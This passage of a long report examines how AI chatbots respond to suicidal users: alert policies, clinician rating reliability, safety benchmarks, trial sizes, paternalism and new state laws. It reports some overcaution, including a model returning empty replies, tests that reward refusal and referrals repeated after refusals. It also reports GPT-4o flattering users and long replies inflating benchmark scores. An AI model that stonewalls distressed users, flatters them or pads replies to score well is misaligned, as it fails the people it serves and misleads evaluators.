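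The findings are also preliminary and come from one county, and they combine suicides with overdoses, some of which will have been accidents. They don't apply to patients whom every physician would hospitalize, and hospitalization may save some of those people. They also don't show whether being taken to hospital by the police helps or harms someone, because everyone in the study had already been brought in for evaluation.

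Even so, Emanuel and colleagues cite other research that suggests the same thing. A Californian study of people who came to emergency departments after self-harm found no clear evidence that hospitalization reduced their risk of suicide. In another study, patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later. This might be because the most unwell patients are also the most likely to be coerced.

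If a company sent the police to users because of what they typed, many of those users would probably be borderline cases, and the evidence gives little reason to think a psychiatric hold would help them. But someone who has already harmed themselves needs emergency medical care, which this study did not assess.

### How many alerts would be wrong

A company also has to identify the right people, which is hard when very few users are in danger. OpenAI estimates that 1,500 in every million users disclose suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose the company's software flags 99% of them, or 1,485 people. The table shows how many of the other 998,500 users it would flag by mistake at three error rates, which are again invented for illustration.

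| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1,485 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 1,485 | 100 | 6% |

The software in the first row correctly classifies 99% of users who are in danger and 99% of those who are not, but almost nine in ten of its flags are wrong because the second group is more than 600 times as large as the first.

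Human review can reduce the number of wrong alerts. Suppose that reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags in the first row and 5% of the wrong ones. They would send about 1,840 alerts, of which 27% would be wrong. But they would also reject the flags for about 150 people who had disclosed planning or intent, in addition to the 15 people the software had missed.

Review also takes time. With 900 million users, the software in the first row would produce about 10.3 million flags a week. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need roughly 21,500 full-time reviewers. It manages with what it calls a small team partly because its alerts cover only people who have signed up or linked an account. A law that required alerts for everyone would force companies to hire far more reviewers or flag only the most obvious cases, and so miss more people in danger.

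Alerts may also be more accurate for people who sign up, because people who have been suicidal may be more likely to enroll. If 2% of enrolled users disclose planning or intent in a given week, the share of flags in the first row that are wrong falls from 87% to 33%, before anyone reviews them.

In this calculation, a flag is correct if the user really did disclose planning or intent. Most of those users would have survived the week even if the company had done nothing. They may still be glad that a friend checked on them, but far fewer would be glad to see the police. So the company should require much stronger evidence to send emergency services than to alert a friend.

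### A rule for adults

The company should invite every adult to name a trusted contact when they open an account. Wilcox told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature before any emergency, and Whiteside's groups wanted to make the choice while they were calm. The chatbot should mention the feature again if a user talks about suicide. Both times, the company should explain what the contact will and won't be told, and it could let users decide whether a notice may include a plan they have described. Reviewers should send a notice only when the user seems to have some intention to act, because a friend who hears about every dark thought may stop taking the notices seriously.

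If an adult intends to attempt suicide soon and has not chosen a contact, the chatbot should offer a live connection to a counsellor and help the user make it. The company should call emergency services without the user's consent only if the user appears to have seriously harmed themselves or to be about to do so, cannot or will not call, and can be located. It should publish this policy so users know about it before they disclose anything.

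Crisis lines also treat this as a last resort. Counsellors at 988 first try to agree with the caller on how to stay safe, but they can send emergency services without permission if they believe the person's life is in immediate danger. A chatbot should not hide this from a user who is afraid of the police. If the company itself never sends alerts, the chatbot could write:

> I don't contact the police or anyone else about what you tell me, but I can't promise that nobody at the company will read it. If you text 988, the counsellor will try to work out with you how to stay safe. They can send emergency services without your permission if they believe your life is in immediate danger. You can ask about that before you tell them anything else. What are you most afraid would happen?

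The last question matters because the user may be afraid of something other than the police, such as leaving a sick husband without care or going back to hospital. Varadarajan and colleagues likewise recommend explaining what a proposed connection would involve.

### Why minors need a different rule

OpenAI sends alerts about adults only if they have turned alerts on, but alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's are on unless the parent turns them off. The teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI then tells the parent. The company accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers that better than staying silent.

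Alerting parents is a reasonable choice for minors. Parents are responsible for their children's safety and can act on an alert by staying with the child and making the home safer. A mistaken alert to a parent is also much less harmful than a mistaken police visit. But OpenAI has not shown that its alerts prevent suicide attempts, and teenagers who know about them may stop confiding in ChatGPT, just as adults might.

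Maria Raine, a therapist and the mother of Adam Raine, has campaigned for alerts. She said that ChatGPT had known her son was suicidal with a plan, and that "no one was notified." ArcaMax reported that she went to Sacramento in 2026 to support two California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023, which would require makers of companion chatbots to notify parents, change their designs and undergo regular audits. The industry broadly opposed both bills.

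A duty to notify parents works only if the company knows who the parents are. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing software that estimates ChatGPT users' ages, and it says it applies its teenage settings when it is unsure of a user's age. Those settings can limit what a teenager sees, but they can't alert a parent who has never linked an account.

Parents are also the wrong people to alert in some families. A teenager may be suicidal because of what happens at home, or may not have told their parents that they are gay. The notice should therefore say only what the parent needs to know to keep the child safe, and the company should let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. Before an alert goes out, the chatbot could write:

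> I'm worried that you might act on this, so someone may contact your mum or dad to help keep you safe. They won't get a copy of what you wrote. Is there any reason it wouldn't be safe for them to know?

If the teenager says that a parent is hurting them, a reviewer should see that answer before anyone sends the alert. The reviewer can then contact child protection services or the second adult instead of the parent. If the teenager is about to attempt suicide, the reviewer should call emergency services and tell them why it may not be safe to involve the parent.

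## Checking responses: clinicians' ratings and safety tests

Once a company has chosen a rule, it has to check that its chatbot follows the rule and that the replies are good. Most companies and researchers ask clinicians to grade the replies, or have a language model grade them as clinicians would. The grades mean little unless clinicians broadly agree on what a good reply is.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

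Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this with three psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, with problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD, and collected 90 replies each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists practised using the rating scales together for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them, scoring eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm, from 1 to 5.

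The researchers measured agreement among the psychiatrists with a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences in the quality of the replies rather than differences among the raters. A coefficient of 1 means that all of the variation comes from the replies, and 0 means that none of it does. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

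The psychiatrists' coefficients ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. The coefficient for all eight qualities together was 0.269, so nearly three-quarters of the variation came from the raters or from chance.

A coefficient can also be low because the replies are much alike. On the two harm scales, one psychiatrist's average ratings were above 4.7 out of 5, so they could vary little between replies. But that can't explain the ratings for stating an AI's limits, where one psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and another 2.1. Of the 170 replies that the first rated 4, the second rated 163 as 2.

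The three psychiatrists' ratings of replies to suicidal users were on average 0.60 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.46 points for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the areas of widest disagreement, although disagreement was very slightly wider for replies about hallucinations in their data. The psychiatrists disagreed about nearly every topic, and the gap between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale.

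### What an average hides

Companies usually average such ratings, which can hide disagreement. If three psychiatrists give a reply 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if all three had given it 3. If all three give it 3, they agree that the reply is mediocre, and the company should improve it. But when the ratings are 1, 3 and 5, one psychiatrist finds the reply excellent and another finds it as bad as a reply can be, so the company won't know what to change until it asks them why. The average also depends on which psychiatrists the company chooses. Replacing the one who gave 1 with someone who would give 5 would raise the average for the same reply to 4.3.

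Jafari and colleagues did ask why, and found three different outlooks among the psychiatrists. One put safety first and began with whether a reply could hurt someone. Another put engagement first, because a safe reply can be so cold that the user closes the chat and doesn't try again. The strictest had a culturally informed outlook. A reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot can't know who is reading, so this psychiatrist wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and 332 of the 360 got a 2 for stating their limits.

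The three psychiatrists could all use the scale correctly and still disagree about the weak reply discussed earlier, in which the chatbot says it can't discuss the topic and gives the number for 988. The safety-first psychiatrist would probably pass it because nothing in it is dangerous. The engagement-first psychiatrist would probably fail it. The culturally informed psychiatrist would want to know whether this user could safely call 988, and would mark the reply down for not mentioning that it came from an AI.

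That is why Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have fixed the problem. Raters who talk until they agree may only be conforming to one another. But each outlook belonged to a single psychiatrist, so the study can't show how common any of them is. All three psychiatrists also trained in the United States.

The researchers suggest asking raters to state their outlook before they start and keeping their ratings separate, which costs a company almost nothing. The company can also treat wide disagreement about a reply as a reason to have a person look more closely at that kind of conversation.

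### Agreement on a fixed rubric

Clinicians agreed much more in a study by Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. The researchers checked VERA-MH, an automated safety test from Spring Health, an American mental health company. Language models played ten fictional users with different levels of suicide risk and held 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

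Three clinicians from a group of six graded each conversation in five areas: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of an AI. They filled in a form with 30 specific items rather than picking a number from 1 to 5, and their answers determined whether the chatbot's behavior in each area counted as best practice, suboptimal or potentially harmful.

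Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Jafari and colleagues also calculated a version of this measure for their psychiatrists and got 0.15.

When two clinicians gave different grades, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other, because a single item can decide the grade. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback between batches, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

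The two studies are compatible because the form covers things that a careful reader can find in the text. Clinicians with different outlooks can all see whether a chatbot named a 24-hour crisis service, though they may still disagree about whether that was the right moment to name it. If a company wrote a rubric that gave a point for every message containing a crisis line, clinicians would give almost identical scores. Gemini 3.7 Flash would get nearly full marks, because it was still repeating its referral after ten refusals in 99% of test conversations.

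Three clinicians graded the same conversations in two ways for *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test from the AI data company Scale AI. Their agreement was 0.64 on whether replies met specific criteria, such as giving the 988 number, but only 0.03 on whether each reply was safe and 0.05 on whether they would send it.

Coefficients of this kind can be close to zero when nearly all the ratings are the same, so those figures may overstate how often the clinicians disagreed. But the criteria were also only loosely related to the clinicians' overall judgment. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for replies the clinician would not have sent.

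A rubric can get clinicians to agree on whether a reply states the AI's limits without settling whether it should. Jafari's psychiatrists agreed less about these statements than about any other quality. The DistressBench clinicians gave the same verdict 92.8% of the time, because they only had to check whether the reply contained such a statement, and hardly any did. The rubrics included this criterion because a language model, working from a fixed list of topics, had put it in every first draft. The clinicians who revised the drafts mostly kept it but gave it little weight.

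OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when they scored ChatGPT's replies. This raw percentage includes agreement by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time. OpenAI's figure might therefore reflect fairly good agreement beyond chance or very little, depending on how many replies the clinicians approved.

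OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer test that the company developed with more than 80 mental health experts. A panel of that size makes the average rating steadier, because one unusual rater counts for less, but it can't resolve disagreements about what a reply should do.

### Lay people and experts on one questionnaire

Researchers can compare people with and without clinical training using an older questionnaire, the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, now in a version called SIRI-2. It contains 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies. For example, when a patient says that nobody cares whether they live or die, one reply is to say that the patient sounds isolated, and the other is to ask why they think nobody cares.

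The test-taker rates each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance between those ratings and the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better. Someone who is one point away from the experts on every reply scores 48. The best possible score is 12.9 rather than 0, presumably because test-takers rate in whole numbers and the experts' averages fall between them.

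McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, collected scores from earlier studies and gave the test to three chatbots in July 2024.

| Who took the test | Score without training, or training not recorded | Score after suicide intervention training |
|---|---|---|
| American school staff | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| American counselors with a master's degree | 54.7 | 41.0 |
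| British front-line health workers | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| Belgian crisis line volunteers | 47.5 | – |
| American doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 | – |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 | – |
| Belgian general practitioners | 51.1 | – |
| Italian general practitioners | 91.1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | – |

Untrained school staff did about as well as untrained counselors and Italian psychiatrists. After training, the counselors improved by almost 14 points and the school staff by 3. On this measure, experience with suicidal people or specific training seems to matter more than a clinical job title.

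The scores come from separate studies in different languages, though, and the 40-point gap between Italian and Belgian general practitioners is too large for differences in medicine to explain. School staff also represent the public only roughly, since many of them deal with distressed young people. The questionnaire records what people think a clinician should say to a patient, which may differ from what they would want to hear themselves.

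The chatbots' scores are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of any group of people in the table, but all three chatbots tended to rate replies too highly, and ChatGPT-4o scored 40 of the 48 higher than the experts did. McBain and colleagues point out that judging someone else's reply is different from talking to a suicidal person.

Another weakness of SIRI-2 is that it treats the average rating from a 1990s expert panel as the right answer, so someone who scores badly may have poor judgment or may agree with a minority of experts.

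### What current tests count

Newer tests have chatbots write their own replies, usually to simulated users, but they measure different things. VERA-MH checks for potentially harmful behavior in each of five areas. DistressBench, published in October 2026, consists of 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, and the score is the percentage that the chatbot's last reply meets, with important criteria counting for more. Transluce, whose simulations were discussed earlier, tracks 14 behaviors.

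Which chatbot looks best can depend on what a test measures. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test of 300 role plays from the company Mpathic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on safety and helpfulness combined, but Mpathic singled out GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

In DistressBench, the median chatbot met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation with practical steps. Overall, the median chatbot met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Scores hardly changed with urgency, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning to act and 70.5% when the user only had thoughts of it.

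VERA-MH found a similar weakness. In half of its 90 conversations, the automated grader judged the chatbot potentially harmful because it never clarified whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The chatbots were older than the ones Nepal and colleagues tested, and the simulated users were often vague about what they meant.

Long replies score better on DistressBench, because a chatbot that says more is likely to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, more than twice the median for all 25 chatbots, and it fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too large, since a safety plan takes up space. But a person in crisis may not read 747 words, so a company that trained its chatbot to raise this score could make its replies less likely to be read.

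A test that rewards refusal has the opposite problem. When Rein and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 through a developer API, it returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. DistressBench scores an empty reply as zero, whereas a test that counted every refusal as safe would have given it full marks.

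The simulated user's location also affects which faults a test can catch. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 29 chatbots, most of them built for mental health. None gave a reply that the researchers considered adequate, and of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a number for another country. DistressBench could miss that fault because its criteria assume American services, so a company with users in Nigeria has to write its own criteria.

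The automated graders also make mistakes. Bentley and colleagues compared four language models' grades with those of their clinicians and found that the models missed between 15% and 23% of the behavior that most clinicians had graded as potentially harmful. A company should therefore have people read a sample of the conversations that passed, as well as the ones that failed.

Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. The clinicians who graded the VERA-MH conversations rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average, and noticed that the users repeated themselves. Transluce tried to make its simulations more realistic by using information about real conversations. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations.

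### Two very different referral rates

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) introduced DistressBench to TIME's readers and reported that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". But in the audit of declined referrals, 99.7% of first replies included a referral. Both findings can be right because the researchers counted different things.

Rein and colleagues looked at conversations in which a chatbot had met every criterion for recognizing the crisis. In 35.3% of these, its last reply missed at least one step on the clinician's list of resources, such as naming a particular service or suggesting a way to stay safe. A reply that gave the 988 number could still fail if it left out another step. Nepal and colleagues, by contrast, counted any referral.

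Rein and colleagues read 200 of the failures. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot had at some point encouraged the user to contact a person or service, and in 77% it had mentioned a crisis line or emergency service. Failures made up 35.3% of recognized crises, so the 5.5% of failures with no referral to human help amount to about 2% of recognized crises (0.353 × 0.055 = 0.019).

| What the researchers counted | Share |
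|---|---|
| First replies with any referral, in the audit by Nepal and colleagues | 99.7% |
| Recognized crises in DistressBench where the last reply missed at least one resource step | 35.3% |
| Recognized crises in DistressBench with no route to human help in the last reply | about 6% |
| Recognized crises in DistressBench with no route to human help at all | about 2% |

The last two rows are estimates from the sample of 200. The share of conversations with no referral across all of DistressBench is probably higher than 2%, because these figures leave out every conversation in which the chatbot failed to recognize the crisis. Crises are also harder to recognize in DistressBench than in the audit, where every user began by mentioning death or suicide. Many DistressBench users are grieving, angry or lonely, and almost a quarter only hint at their distress.

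Chatbots rarely fail to refer a user who has clearly disclosed suicidal thoughts. More often, the referral is too general for the situation. Someone who has told a chatbot about a suicide plan needs more than advice to consider talking to a professional.

Some of the missing steps might not have helped. Rein and colleagues showed chatbots their own failed replies next to ones that met the criterion, and the chatbots usually chose their own. When the missing step concerned resources, the chatbots defended the omission as correct in 39.4% of cases. A chatbot's rating of its own reply is weak evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that their test can't show whether the chatbots or the criterion is clinically correct.

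### From scores to suicide attempts

None of these tests measures whether a reply prevents suicide attempts, because their users are simulated. Bentley and colleagues say they don't yet know whether VERA-MH results predict what happens to real users, and Rein and colleagues don't claim a link between DistressBench scores and real harm.

A company would need a randomised trial to find out whether higher-scoring responses lead to better outcomes for users. Comparing the scores of real conversations with what happened to the users afterwards wouldn't show this, because a chatbot may score lowest in conversations with the people in greatest danger.

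Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 2% of the users who disclose suicidal thoughts attempt suicide in the next three months, and that a better reply would cut this to 1.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, researchers need this many people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

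If the outcome rates are 2% in one group and 1.6% in the other, the study needs about 17,300 people per group. The table gives the number needed for other outcomes. All the rates are assumptions, because nobody has published the real ones for chatbot users.

| Outcome | Assumed change | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with another person | 30% to 35% | 1,400 |
| Suicide attempt | 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
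| Suicide attempt | 2% to 1.6% | 17,300 |
| Death by suicide | 0.05% to 0.04% | 706,000 |

One reply is unlikely to halve the number of attempts, so the third row is more realistic than the second. Many participants would also not answer the follow-up questions. If only 41.3% did, as in the Koko trial, researchers would have to enroll about 42,000 people per group, or 84,000 in all.

That many participants is far more than a university research team could recruit, but it is only about 6% of the 1.35 million people estimated to disclose suicidal planning or intent to ChatGPT each week, so the largest companies have enough users. The harder problems are asking for consent from someone in crisis and finding out afterwards who attempted suicide. A follow-up questionnaire would miss everyone who died, and people who survived an attempt may be the least likely to answer it. With participants' permission,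 researchers could find many of these missed cases in hospital and death records.

A company could start with the first row of the table and test whether a different reply gets more users to contact another person. If users responded at the same rate as on Koko, it would need to enroll about 6,700 of them. The test would measure what people did, which scores on simulated conversations cannot do, but it would not show that the reply prevents suicide attempts.

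## Deciding whose view should prevail

No trial has yet shown which reply prevents the most suicide attempts, but a company still has to write a rule for its chatbot while clinicians, users and the public disagree. Research can settle some of their disagreements, but others would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts.

### What the disagreement is about

Whether asking about suicide plants the idea is a factual question, and research shows fairly clearly that it does not, so the popularity of the belief should carry no weight. Other factual questions are still open. For example, nobody knows whether repeating a crisis line number persuades anyone to call, and we can't settle that by relying on a clinician's confidence or a user's irritation.

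People who agree on the facts may still have different aims. Suppose that a policy of alerting relatives would prevent ten suicide attempts a year but reveal the suicidal thoughts of 5,000 people who wanted to keep them private. A bereaved mother might readily support the policy, while a man whose relatives have called the police on him might accept both numbers and still oppose it. Safety, privacy and being heard are all reasonable things to want, and no trial can show how much of one is worth giving up for another.

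Lay people also disagree among themselves. AI users without recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that begin with resources or a handoff, while those with several risk markers had almost no preference. A company that says users want the crisis line first therefore has to specify which users.

Many disputes combine these kinds of disagreement. An argument about calling the police involves a factual question (whether it saves lives), a conflict between aims (safety and liberty) and a disagreement between families and users. It makes sense to start with the facts, because some people will stop supporting a policy once they learn that it doesn't work.

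### What clinicians know

Clinicians can claim to know more about what helps, because they have seen many patients after a crisis passed and can read the trials, while a user sees their own conversation. For example, safety plans seem to reduce suicidal behavior without making people feel less suicidal, so users who went by their feelings might not choose one.

A crisis can also change what a person wants. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who had discussed trusted contacts with her support groups. She describes overwhelming suicidal thoughts as an altered state in which the mind fixes on escape, and hope and memories of past resilience are hard to reach. People in that state may not realize that their feelings will probably be less intense in a few days, or even a few hours.

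Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished a soft form from a hard one. Soft paternalism permits interference only when the choice isn't really voluntary, perhaps because the person is confused or misinformed, or for long enough to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of someone who is informed and thinking clearly. If Whiteside is right, a chatbot that withholds information about suicide methods is mostly practising the soft kind, because it protects someone who may well feel differently within days.

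A crisis can distort a user's judgment about dying without distorting their wish to keep the police away, which they may have held for years. Knowing what a response is likely to do also doesn't qualify a psychiatrist to decide what it should aim for. A psychiatrist can tell a patient how likely a hospital stay is to help, but not how much the patient should mind being there. And when psychiatrists grade the same reply in opposite ways, "the clinical view" may just be the view of whichever psychiatrist the company hired.

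Clinicians also have their own reasons for caution. Tang and colleagues point out that clinicians are bound by a duty of care and the principle of doing no harm, while users live with the consequences. A clinician can defend a referral even if the patient never goes, which may be partly why professionals like referrals more than users do.

### What users have at stake

Suicidal thoughts do not by themselves remove a person's capacity to decide. Doctors who assess capacity usually check whether a patient can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to them, reason about the options and state a choice. They start by presuming that an adult has capacity, and they assess it separately for each decision. A user who reasons badly about whether life will improve may still reason well about whether to phone a stranger while the children are asleep next door.

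A chatbot can't assess a user's capacity to make decisions from a few typed messages. It shouldn't assume that a suicidal user lacks this capacity, but it can't rule this out, since the user may be drunk or psychotic. This uncertainty is a reason to be strict about anything irreversible and to leave other choices to the user.

A reply that drives the user away also can't do much to help them. On Speaking of Suicide, Freedenthal cites a study of people who died by suicide, which found that half had denied having suicidal thoughts when asked in the last week of their lives. Some may have been telling the truth at the time, but she thinks many were probably hiding their intentions. If a chatbot takes control too readily, people might hide their suicidal thoughts from it too.

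A clinician who cites "the evidence" to dismiss what a patient wants is neglecting part of evidence-based medicine. In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) defined the practice as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. They wanted clinicians to combine research with their own expertise, which included attention to patients' rights and preferences.

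However, the definition concerns one patient and a clinician who has met them, and a survey can't show what that patient wants. Even if 80% of users approve of crisis lines, a particular user may not. The definition therefore supports asking the user what they want much more than it supports basing replies on opinion polls.

The best objection to letting users' views prevail is that other people also live with the consequences, and that death ends the user's chance to change their mind. A user who survives can still complain about a reply they resented. Users can also approve of harmful replies. For example, someone convinced that they are a burden may give a high rating to a chatbot that agrees.

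### Choices made before a crisis

People can reduce this conflict by deciding in advance. While they are well, some psychiatric patients write down how they want others to treat them if they become ill. Ethicists call the binding version a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens and to ignore him if he begged for release.

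A chatbot could offer something similar in its settings. A user might write, "If I'm suicidal, ask me what happened before you mention a hotline. I hate phone calls. Tell Sam if I say I have a plan." The chatbot would then follow the user's own preferences, and clinicians would have less reason to worry that the crisis had produced them.

A user in crisis may know something they did not know when they were calm and asked the chatbot to tell Sam. For example, Sam may since have become violent. If the user now asks the chatbot not to tell Sam, it should ask why, and a reason like that should cancel the earlier instruction. "I just don't want anyone to stop me" should not cancel it, because the user gave the instruction for that situation.

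Some standing instructions deserve less weight. Whiteside told Frances that some suicidal people tell a chatbot never to refer them to a professional. They may have written this during a crisis, and it rules out help rather than specifying what kind they want. A company can let users decide how the chatbot offers help, but it shouldn't let them switch off every mention of other people. Most users will never write any instructions, so the company still needs a default.

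### The public's claim

Most people will never receive one of these replies, but any of them could lose someone who did. They also have a claim to be heard as citizens, because an individual user can't negotiate with OpenAI or Google, and a company that profits from conversations shouldn't be the only judge of when they become dangerous. A minimum standard for all companies also prevents any one of them from attracting customers by being more permissive. In a press release from the California State Senate, Matthew and Maria Raine said that companies had released chatbots to children "with vastly inadequate protections".

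The public is sometimes wrong about what is dangerous, and lawmakers don't hear from everybody. Bereaved parents can testify about a death, but someone a chatbot helped would have to tell a public hearing that they had been suicidal, which few people will want to do. Companies have no such trouble getting heard, and McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

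The public therefore has a strong claim to set minimum protections and hold companies to account, but a much weaker claim to decide how a chatbot words its replies to suicidal users.

### How companies already decide

One way companies settle these conflicts is by training the model on people's ratings. Raters compare possible replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Some raters are paid workers who have to imagine being the user. Others are users who tap a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

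Paid raters' preferences can override those of the people who will receive the reply. Suppose that 95 of every 100 raters have never been suicidal, and 70% of them prefer to see a crisis line before anything else. Of the five who have been suicidal, only one agrees. Overall, 67.5% of raters prefer the crisis line first, so the model learns to lead with it, even though four of the five raters who have been suicidal would rather it didn't.

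Ratings from users in the conversation avoid that problem but reward whatever feels good at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too easily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Ratings may also miss users who close the app in despair without leaving one.

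Companies also write rules that override what users like. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models behave. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude and can add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, as long as they don't conflict with the constitution. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and it automatically blocks replies that its software flags as violating its safety training.

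Such rules involve judgments about aims as well as facts. Freedenthal quotes Sam Altman's principle for ChatGPT, "Treat our adult users like adults", which gives adults as much freedom as possible short of harm. She also reports that he said OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with anyone under 18, even in fiction. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes a milder approach, in which the model discusses suicide with teenagers but takes extra care, and notes that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. The two approaches would treat a 15-year-old who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts very differently, and the research on asking about suicide favours careful discussion.

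Clinicians advise on a chatbot's rules and grade its replies. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports that more than 170 clinicians contributed guidance to OpenAI and received over 1,800 replies to review. Experts judged that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* says the company worked with mental health experts to help ChatGPT connect an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress.

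The company chooses these advisers and can still reject their advice. Tang and colleagues write that AI companies typically design refusals with little input from the people who experience them or from clinicians.

A company can sometimes satisfy both groups by showing the crisis line separately from the chatbot's reply. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes a small AI model that scans conversations in the Claude app and displays a banner when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. The banner links to services from ThroughLine, whose list covers more than 170 countries. A banner like this satisfies people who want the crisis line shown immediately, and the chatbot can still begin by asking what happened.

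### What the law requires

California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. It covers anyone who offers users in the state a "companion chatbot", meaning an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a person's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some voice assistants. The law doesn't name any products, but it probably covers general-purpose chatbots that remember earlier conversations.

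The company must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must require the chatbot to show a crisis line to any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish the details on its website. From July 2027, it must also report to the state each year how many of these notices it has shown. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

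By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Only Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a chatbot to provide "additional intervention" if a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The company must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what that intervention is. But the law covers only chatbots designed to simulate a human-like relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so it may not apply to some general-purpose assistants.

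California passed a second law in September 2026, this one for minors. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, and Maria Raine had campaigned for it (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). In October, New York enacted a law banning a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirement |
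|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Show a crisis line to users who express suicidal thoughts |
| Washington HB 2225 | 2027 | Refer users to crisis resources through automated or human replies |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 2027 | Give the 988 line, or a youth line for under-25s, and intervene further if the thoughts continue |
| New York's October 2026 law (minors) | January 2027 | Do not encourage secrecy, flatter the child or pose as a real person |
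| California SB 1119 (minors) | July 2027 | If a child is in imminent danger, notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line |

SB 1119 will require companies to act when a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child, either by alerting a parent or by connecting the child to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stronger duty, to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A company that notifies a parent must tell the child, and it must not send a notice that could put the child at risk of serious harm. OpenAI supported the bill, although much of the industry had opposed it.

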